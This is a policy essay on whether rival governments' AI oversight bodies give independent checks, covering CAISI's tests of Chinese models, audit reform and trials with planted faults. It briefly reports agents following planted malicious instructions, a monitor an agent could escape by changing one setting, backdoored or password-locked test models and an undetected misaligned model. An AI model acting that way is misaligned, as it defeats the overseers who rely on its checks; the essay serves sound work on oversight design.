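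## Whether rivalry between states makes oversight bodies independent

Members of the Network share tests because their governments are mostly on good terms. Governments that distrust one another have less reason to share anything, and some have opposite interests in the same company. A large American developer can offer the US government jobs, tax revenue and military technology, but it has little to offer the Chinese government, whose officials might want to expose its faults. A Chinese developer has the same difficulty with the US government. One company is therefore unlikely to capture the regulators of two rival states.

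This argument holds only if rival bodies rely on different experts, access and methods, and if their disagreements are evidence about the model and not only about the governments.

### How far the four systems differ

The American, European, British and Chinese systems have different purposes. CAISI tests for threats to national security and has a duty to advance American interests. Its mandate, as NIST describes it, includes looking for backdoors in "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The EU AI Office checks whether developers obey a law. UK AISI focuses on security risks such as hacking and weapons. China's main system checks whether services offered to the public follow the state's rules, especially on political content.

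The table lists the main things that each system does not share with the other three.

| System | Experts | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Specialists from US security agencies | Classified testing of American models | Private tests, including one of software engineering |
| EU AI Office | A scientific panel that can prompt an investigation | Legal power to demand a model's code and weights | Assessment against the AI Act |
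| UK AISI | Its own technical staff | Its own voluntary agreements with developers | Its own hacking tests and studies of misbehaviour |
| China's regulators | State laboratories and ministry researchers | Compulsory filing for services offered in China | Tests of political content |

The three Western bodies have more in common than their purposes suggest. All three have links to METR, and CAISI runs some of its tests on UK AISI's Inspect. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the American and British institutes among one company's outside testers, and both examined hacking, biological and chemical risks. Britain's separate agreements with developers gave it less independence than they seemed to, as September's dispute over early access showed.

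### What China's regulators check

China is outside the Network, so its system should be the most independent of the four. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that a company offering a generative AI service there normally has to file the algorithm with the central internet regulator and the service with the regulator's provincial office. The rules cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. By the end of October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

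Another 955 applications had registered only with a local office, because they run on models that had already been filed. If the regulator misjudged one of those models, every application built on it could have the same fault.

Much of China's AI testing covers things that Western institutes do not consider dangerous. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research showing that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) describes Chinese tests that include questions from hundreds of real exam papers, among them a mock civil service exam. DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen have taken such tests, but Meta's Llama models have not.

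China's regulators are less likely to catch a catastrophic danger that Western institutes have missed. Officials still care more about political content than about catastrophic misuse or loss of control, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that China's rules for advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming, testing that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. Zhang thinks the rules depend mainly on researchers' ethics and quick reports to the government, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their models in mainland China, so the filing system gives Chinese officials no information about them.

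#### The AI Safety and Development Association

China does have organisations that study catastrophic risks. The best known abroad is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris and describes itself as China's counterpart to the Western institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which drew on dozens of interviews, found that CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad and advises the government, and showed few signs of testing models itself. Singer and colleagues suggest that this role lets China take part in international discussions without placing binding rules on its own developers.

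Several of CnAISDA's members do test models, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a state research academy, though Singer and colleagues say the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. CAICT compared Chinese and foreign tests and found that they use similar approaches but cover different topics, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. It found that foreign testers are more interested in frontier risks and Chinese testers are more interested in compliance with domestic laws and values.

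Chinese testers can also examine released foreign models without permission from a Western government. Concordia AI, the safety group behind the newsletter, runs a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The platform covers hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. Western evaluators study much the same dangers.

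The overlap comes partly from shared ideas. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a Chinese technical report, cites Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when introducing the subject. Some of the people overlap too. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of CnAISDA's leading figures, is a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). UK AISI helps run that report's secretariat, and the report's industry reviewers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China nominated someone to the report's expert panel, but the United States is not listed among the countries that did.

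These links weaken the argument from rivalry where it matters most, on catastrophic risks. China's system is least independent of the West on those risks, because the Chinese experts who worry most about them also have the closest ties to Western researchers. It is most independent on political content. The links don't mean that anyone controls Chinese testing from abroad, and the report's writers had full discretion over its content.

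### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's series of reports on Chinese models is the clearest case of one rival checking another's products. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, that model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

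NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that CAISI's report made clear that "American AI dominates". An evaluator whose boss wants that answer deserves some suspicion, but other evidence supports much of what CAISI has found.

In spring 2026, for example, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI put it about eight months behind, and said it had committed to its set of tests before seeing the scores. On a public science test, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

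The private tests therefore showed a gap that the developer's own report did not. Leaked questions may explain part of the discrepancy, but the tests also measure different skills. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index of AI capabilities, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is close to CAISI's figure.

CAISI has also published results that don't suit American companies. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's best model cost more to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused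 to help with ten tasks that involved building working attacks.

Private testers rated GLM-5.2 more highly. Two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it level with leading American models at investigating cyberattacks and finding software flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). It scored 21% on CAISI's test of building attacks from known flaws, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. Both results could be right, since a model may be better at finding a flaw than at exploiting it.

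Some of CAISI's testing choices affect which models look safer. It tested the American models' safeguards with their outside filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service, and it acknowledges that testing the service might give different results. This approach makes sense for judging what a criminal could do with a downloaded model, but it is less useful for judging whether an ordinary customer would be safer with Z.ai's service or an American one.

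CAISI was independent of DeepSeek and Z.ai largely because anyone could download their models. A friendly institute in London or Tokyo could have run similar tests. Rivalry gave CAISI a reason to test the models, but would not have given it access to a closed Chinese model.

#### Opposite standards

Two rival bodies can agree on a measurement and still give opposite verdicts. CAISI tests how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's views. It reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. An American official might count the higher figure as a fault and a Chinese official as compliance. Anyone who wants to know how the model behaves can still use the measurement, but a bare "pass" or "fail" would mostly show which government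 ran the test.

### Two bodies with opposite biases

Honest errors and opposed biases have different effects. Suppose an American institute and a Chinese one both test American models, half of which are dangerous. The American institute favours its own country's industry, so it objects to only 30% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. The Chinese institute distrusts American companies, so it objects to 95% of the dangerous models and 85% of the safe ones. Apart from these biases, their errors are unrelated.

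| American verdict | Chinese verdict | How often this happens | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Objects | 74% | 45% |
| Objects | Objects | 16% | 87% |
| Approves | Approves | 9% | 20% |
| Objects | Approves | 1% | 67% |

Each institute gives the verdict its government would like about three times in four. After two separate tests, a third country that started with a 50% estimate of danger would lower it only to 45%, so it would have learned almost nothing. It learns much more when an institute goes against its bias. That is a good reason to take CAISI's praise of GLM-5.2 more seriously than its criticism, unless the criticism comes with evidence that others can check.

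Counting only the dangers that both institutes miss overstates how well they perform. If one objection is enough to stop a release, they let through only 3.5% of dangerous models, but they also block 86% of safe ones. Under the same rule, two unbiased institutes that each miss 20% of dangerous models and wrongly object to 5% of safe ones would together let through 4% of the dangerous models and block only about 10% of the safe ones.

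Averaging the two institutes' results does not reliably remove their biases. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 50% of trials. If the institutes report 40% and 60%, the average is correct, but if they report 40% and 75%, the average is 57.5%. An outsider cannot tell which case applies without knowing the size of each bias.

A hostile institute can still be useful if it publishes its prompts and records so that others can repeat the test. When China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, a Chinese state company was developing a competing airliner. But the crashes were public, so nobody needed to trust China's motives.

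### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Governments that are not great rivals also disagree. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later, after giving users more information and more control over their data.

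The other EU countries had the same data protection law, and anyone could have known that OpenAI trained its models on text from the internet. The Garante acted on a problem that other authorities had left alone. Within weeks, Europe's data protection authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. One regulator's willingness to act first can therefore add a check even when it has the same laws and evidence as its neighbours.

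In January 2025 the Garante took similar action against DeepSeek. It asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante found this response completely inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The reply was useful evidence for other regulators of what their own citizens could expect from the company.

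The Garante's two orders are easier to trust together than either would be alone, because it raised similar objections to an American company and a Chinese one, and Italy had no developer of comparable size to protect. But the Garante was checking privacy, so its orders are little evidence of whether either company's models could help someone build a weapon.

### National responses to Grok's sexualised images

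In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking its AI system, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the country's online safety law, the European Commission opened one under its rules for large platforms, and California's attorney general opened another. X restricted the feature that month.

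These authorities disagreed about how quickly and strongly to act, but they did not need one another to discover the problem, because Grok had posted the images in public. Rivalry between states also doesn't explain their different responses very well, since Britain is a close American ally and California is home to much of the American AI industry. Different laws and attitudes to sexual images probably explain more.

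As with the 737 MAX, independent powers helped mainly after the harm was visible. The episode doesn't show that any of these authorities would have found the fault before release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) later gave failing grades to Grok's developer, xAI, as well as DeepSeek in China and Mistral in Europe. Because the index failed companies from three competing regions, it is harder to dismiss as a defense of any one of them.

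### Limits on CAISI's public reports

A rival's findings help other countries only if it publishes them. On 9 June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its evaluations while the government carried out the president's new AI executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which linked the decision to fears that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies.

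Senator Ted Budd responded to the report by writing to two White House officials on 26 June. He praised CAISI's public work on Chinese models and asked the officials to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Budd, 2026).

The pause was not complete. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so it came out more than a month after the reported instruction. In late November it was the only news item on CAISI's main page. One report can't prove that CAISI has a policy of publishing only about foreign models, and a report on a model that anyone can download reveals no American company's secrets. But the government's AI plan specifically directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

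Selective publication could mislead readers even if every published result were correct. Suppose CAISI tested ten American and ten Chinese models and found serious faults in four of each, but published only the Chinese results. Readers would hear of four faulty Chinese models and no faulty American ones. Institutes abroad would also miss the information most useful to them, since many of their citizens use American models.

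The White House has also intervened in CAISI's staffing. In April it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the centre's head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attribute this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. A White House official said the reason was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

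Hostility to Anthropic is the opposite of capture by Anthropic, but it doesn't make CAISI neutral. An administration that dislikes one American developer and favours another could push its testers to be too harsh on one and too lenient on the other.

### How rivalry can make bodies more alike

The United States has considerable influence over its allies' oversight bodies because most of the leading developers are American. NIST states that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A smaller member that adopts the Network's guidance may therefore be using methods that the Americans shaped partly to compete with China. According to AI Safety in China, Michael Kratsios, one of the two officials the three CAISI staff would report to, told the UN Security Council in 2025 that the United States would "totally reject"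 centralised international control of AI.

Countries also compete to attract developers. Suppose that ten equally attractive countries want one company's new research centre, which is worth 30 to the country that gets it. Each country has a strict safety test that it values at 1, and the company will avoid any country that keeps its test if another does not. If all ten keep the test, each has a one-in-ten chance of winning, worth 3, in addition to the value of the test. A country that drops the test alone is certain to win and gains 29 after subtracting the value of the test, so every country is tempted to drop it. If they all do, the company has weakened ten regulators without lobbying any of them, and each country is left with 2, because it has lost the test and its chance of winning is still one in ten.

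Officials in both China and the United States fear falling behind. China's leaders are "acutely concerned" about falling further behind the United States, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found. In Washington, a draft order would have given agencies 90 days to test new models. President Trump postponed it hours before the planned announcement in May, according to CyberScoop, and the order he signed in June allowed up to 30 days. If such tests delayed every American release, 90 days would use up about three months of the seven-month average lead that Epoch AI measured. An American official who worries about China can easily conclude that the country has no time for thorough tests, and an official in Beijing can reach the same conclusion because China is behind. Chinese interviewees also told the Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave their developers with fewer resources for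 safety tests.

Rivalry can be a common cause in the sense of the beta-factor model, because it gives both governments a reason to test less, and each can use the other as an excuse.

Models from rival countries may share faults too. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment. If the suggestion is true, a Chinese institute that used GLM-5.2 to grade answers might make some of the same mistakes as an American institute that used Opus 4.8, even if the two had never cooperated.

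Better relations between China and the United States would create a different kind of dependence between their oversight bodies. In May 2026 China announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Zhou Bowen, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs a new Chinese group on AI safety standards, has called for countries to explore recognising one another's test results, AI Safety in China reports. If the two countries exchanged evidence and still ran their own tests, each could catch some of the other's mistakes. If each simply accepted the other's results, a model would be checked only by its own country's government, which has the most reason to be lenient.

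## Ways to make oversight bodies less dependent on the same sources

Friendly governments can get independent opinions of a model, but they have to arrange them deliberately. Legal powers like the European Commission's make a body less dependent on developers' permission. Governments can also change how evaluators run their tests, who chooses and pays them, and where the experts come from. Each change reduces reliance on one shared source, though some create a new one.

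### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence about payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The factories chose and paid the auditors, so all the auditors had the same reason to be lenient. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement with the help of the state regulator.

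The experiment covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied to the audits of 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these factories themselves, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
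- In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

In 29% of audits under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often just below it. The new rules cut false reports by 80%. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest improved most. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more honestly under the new ones, so a better choice of firms doesn't explain the result.

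Honest audits cost more. Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, which was probably too little to cover the required measurements. The new fee was almost twice that, and the colleges' visits cost extra.

The old system already had safeguards that people now recommend for AI. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, a team could audit no more than 15 factories a year, and a dishonest auditor could lose its certificate. These rules did not prevent widespread false reporting.

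Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules as a package, so they can't say how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A factory could secretly pay its auditor if there were no repeat visits. Without assignment, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because it would win them work. Assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of an audit.

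AI evaluation is harder to check in this way because two teams can reasonably disagree about what a model's behaviour means, whereas two laboratories measuring the same waste water can expect similar results. Random assignment also works better with the 42 audit firms active in the experiment's first year than with the six organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI named as evaluators in 2026.

### Pooled funds and assigned evaluators

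Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. A law would make developers pay into a common fund, and an independent administrator would choose and assign the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever they concluded. Part of the fund would pay for repeating evaluations, and neither the developers nor the original evaluators could veto this. Another part would help new evaluators enter the market.

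Unlike the Gujarat researchers, the administrator would first judge which evaluators were competent for a particular job, then rotate work among them or hold a competition. Checking competence first makes sense because a lottery among all evaluators might assign a hacking test to a team of biologists. But developers could try to influence the administrator's judgement. They would have less opportunity to do so if the administrator chose among the qualified evaluators by lottery.

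A law can make an industry pay for its own oversight. American drug companies, for instance, have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992. A voluntary fund would be weaker. For example, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta for further money.

A pooled fund stops developers from choosing their evaluators, but it makes every evaluator depend on the fund's administrator. Suppose ten countries use one fund, and industry has a 5% chance of capturing its administrator and, through it, every evaluator. The chance that all ten evaluators fail together is then at least 5%, even if they are otherwise honest. With two independent administrators, each serving five countries and facing the same 5% risk of capture, the minimum would be 0.25%. Kalkar and colleagues want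 a public body to approve the fund's budget and an independent auditor to check its accounts every year. Several of the institutions their plan requires don't exist yet, so governments would have to pay to create them.

Governments could instead pay for evaluations themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department assign federally funded research centres to each evaluation. It estimates that this would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, for about 15 to 30 evaluations a year at first. That is about $0.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluation once the centres are running. Developers would have no control over the centres' income, but the centres would all depend on one department of one government, so the plan would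 do little to protect other countries from a US government decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposes that Congress fund the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, to run a clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities so that defenders could prepare. This would help one evaluator's discovery reach people who depend on another evaluator. But it wouldn't change who pays or chooses the evaluators, and a single office would decide what to do with every report.

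### Rules about people

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to reveal their financial relationships, and companies to use standard terms so that they can't shop for a favourable auditor. Disclosure could help a government choose a second evaluator whose ties differ from the first one's, though it doesn't remove the ties themselves.

Kalkar and colleagues propose that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it, and that evaluators should not sell advice to the companies they assess. The share rule removes an obvious motive for leniency and has few drawbacks, though it may exclude former employees who were paid partly in shares.

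Capping the share of its income that an evaluator can get from one client would make it less dependent on any single developer. A 20% cap, for example, would force an evaluator funded entirely by fees to have at least five clients, which is difficult when there are so few leading developers. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded in January 2026 to promote AI auditing, refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. Evaluators without other donors couldn't afford to do the same. The Gujarat results suggest that income caps may not be enough, because a lenient auditor can attract many small clients as easily as one big one.

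Rotating evaluators does more to limit their personal ties to a developer than their financial dependence on it. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews of a developer, or wait for a set period before taking a job with that developer or a competitor. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and accountants have similar rules. Rotation can also expose a mistake that one person would have repeated every year. But each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit people who may want to work in industry later.

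Charnock and colleagues warn that banning everyone with past ties to a leading developer would probably be impractical and undesirable because so few people have the necessary skills. A ban could even make evaluators more alike. If 15 of the 20 people qualified for a job have worked at a developer, a ban leaves five, who may all have come through the same fellowship. Charnock and colleagues would rather have conflicts of interest disclosed and managed. Where rotation isn't possible, they suggest that colleagues who work outside the developer review the findings. That would weaken the influence of personal friendships, but the reviewers would still share an employer and probably much of their training.

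New training routes would enlarge the pool of qualified people. More than 3,700 people applied to the Federation of American Scientists' policy fellowship in 2026, which suggests that many people are interested in AI policy, though few of the applicants may be able to test a model. Kalkar and colleagues recommend professional certificates and grants for training. They also want evaluation teams to include people who know the places where customers use AI, such as schools. Training takes years, so it can't help with models that developers release next spring. It would reduce dependence on a few charities only if governments or other new funders paid for it.

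### The double-blind test of Gemini

Keeping test questions private protects them from leaking into training data, but an evaluator normally has to send them to the developer's computers to test a closed model. The developer could avoid this by giving the evaluator the model's weights, but would risk losing its most valuable property.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a way around this problem in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from MLCommons, an organisation that runs AI benchmarks. The questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. AVERI could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary,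 frontier-class AI model*. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own secret questions about harmful content in Singapore.

The method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and both sides check that it matches the software they agreed to.
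2. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator uploads the questions and its own code.
3. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either side can hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts may use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should receive them.

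The pilot fell short of this design. Some of Google's code used Google's private functions, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all of the code. Google's services also signed and checked the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust the company whose model they were testing. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge both weaknesses.

Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost. The main obstacles were lawyers' time and code review. The pilot needed only one advanced chip, while the largest models will need many connected machines.

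Double-blind testing makes it safer for institutes to share secret questions. It doesn't correct mistakes in the questions, and a model may still recognise that it is taking a test. Testers also still need the developer's permission, since Google had to agree to the test and supply the model. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score.

AVERI and Singapore's institute used separate questions, but a flaw in the software they shared could expose both sets. OpenMined, the nonprofit that makes the software, thanks Coefficient Giving for years of support, so this protection against leaks depends partly on the field's largest charitable funder.

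### Separate teams and different methods

A second team testing an AI model is most useful if it doesn't start from the first team's instructions. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, students worked separately from the same specification, and many of their programs failed on the same cases. Two testing teams could instead receive only a question, such as whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and each write its own tasks and grading rules. Each team would submit its results before seeing the other's. They could then compare their work and investigate any disagreement.

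The teams could also use different kinds of evidence. Charnock and colleagues describe direct tests of a developer's systems, interviews with its staff and internal records. Direct tests can reveal faults that the developer's documents leave out. In a pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, METR found that a monitor for AI agents covered only activity labelled as coming from one Anthropic product, so an agent could escape it by changing a single setting. Interviews are better at revealing unwritten habits. Littlewood and Miller's mathematics supports mixing methods that fail on different cases, but nobody has yet measured the benefit for AI institutes.

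A developer that knows when evaluators are coming can prepare the same favourable picture for all of them. Unannounced visits, which food and nuclear inspectors already use, would make this harder. They would also be more expensive than scheduled visits, because the developer might have to find staff at short notice or interrupt a large training run.

A second team roughly doubles the work of designing and running a test, requires the developer to give more people access, and makes results harder to compare. A government could limit these drawbacks by using second teams only for tests of the most dangerous abilities and for a random sample of other tests.

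### Measuring how many mistakes two bodies share

Governments could test how independent two oversight bodies are by giving both the same models with planted faults. An organiser might train one model to write insecure code for certain users, and hide another model's knowledge of chemical weapons behind a password. Because the organiser knows every planted fault, it can count how many each body misses and how many both miss.

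Suppose that two bodies test for the same 100 faults and each misses 20. If their mistakes were independent, each fault would have a 20% chance of escaping the first body and a 20% chance of escaping the second, so both would miss about four. Now suppose that they both miss 15:

| | Second body finds the fault | Second body misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **First body finds the fault** | 75 | 5 |
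| **First body misses the fault** | 5 | 15 |

When the first body misses a fault, the second also misses it 75% of the time. Adding the second body therefore reduces the number of undetected faults per 100 only from 20 to 15, rather than to the four expected if the two bodies missed faults independently. The correlation between their misses is (0.15 − 0.04)/0.16, or about 0.69. In the beta-factor model, about 74% of each body's risk of missing a fault would come from causes they share.

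Chance is a very unlikely explanation. Two independent bodies that each missed 20 faults would share 15 or more misses less than once in a billion trials, and eight or more less than 2% of the time. A small trial would reveal much less, because with ten faults and two misses each, independent bodies would share at least one miss about 38% of the time.

The two bodies may have missed many of the same faults because they used the same test, because they received the same restricted access or because some faults were very hard to find. To find out which, the organiser could repeat the trial with a comparable set of faults and change one thing, such as one body's access. If the shared misses then fell from 15 to five, restricted access would probably explain most of them. The trial should also include models without faults, because a body that objected to everything would never miss a fault.

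Bodies may work harder when they know they are in a trial. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among evaluators' normal work where possible, an idea borrowed from forensic laboratories. Hiding a test would be difficult with a famous model but easier with an unnamed version said to come from a developer. Even a hidden trial would mostly measure honest mistakes. To detect leniency towards a real developer, a government would have to repeat some real evaluations, as the engineering colleges did with the factories' readings.

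Cost limits the size of such trials. Evaluating 100 models twice each would take 200 full evaluations and cost about $130 million to $670 million at prices estimated by the Federation of American Scientists. Using ten models with ten faults each would take only 20 evaluations and cost about $13 million to $67 million. But a body that misses one fault in a model may be more likely to miss the others, so this cheaper trial would provide weaker evidence.

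Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. If a single organiser invents them all, the trial will miss any danger the organiser hasn't thought of. Using several organisers with different backgrounds would reduce this problem. They could also include models that went wrong during ordinary training. Charnock and colleagues mention an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", that readily joined in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack even though the company's automated tests had not detected severe misalignment. Other institutes could test such a model to see whether they would have missed the problem too.

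### Whether to pool or divide scarce experts

The main objection to this separation is that it spreads a small number of experts too thinly. A single strong team can discuss difficult cases together, afford better equipment and spend more time on each model. Money is also scarce. IAPS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimates that an expanded CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Ten centres of that size would cost $670 million to $1.55 billion a year to run, far more than most members of the Network could justify.

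Planted faults could help settle whether to divide the experts. Suppose a single pooled team misses ten of the 100 faults, while the two bodies in the earlier example, each with half the experts, miss 20 each. If one warning is enough to make a government act, the two bodies do better than the pooled team when they share fewer than ten misses and worse when they share more. Dividing the experts would be clearly worthwhile if they shared four misses, but if they shared 15, the objection would be right and the government should either merge the teams or make them more different.

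False alarms could change that answer, since two teams will usually raise more of them than one. The objection is also stronger for very specialised work, where half a team may be unable to do the job. Brundage and colleagues suggest consortia and subcontracting when one organisation lacks the expertise. Two teams could then share a rare specialist, such as an expert on a particular virus, and keep the rest of their work separate. However, both teams would repeat any mistakes the specialist made.

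Bodies can also save money by sharing secure computers and basic training while keeping their tasks and grading separate.

A government could have a second team repeat a random fifth of its evaluations, as in Gujarat, rather than all of them. If a second evaluation costs as much as the first, this would add about 20% to the government's testing bill instead of doubling it.
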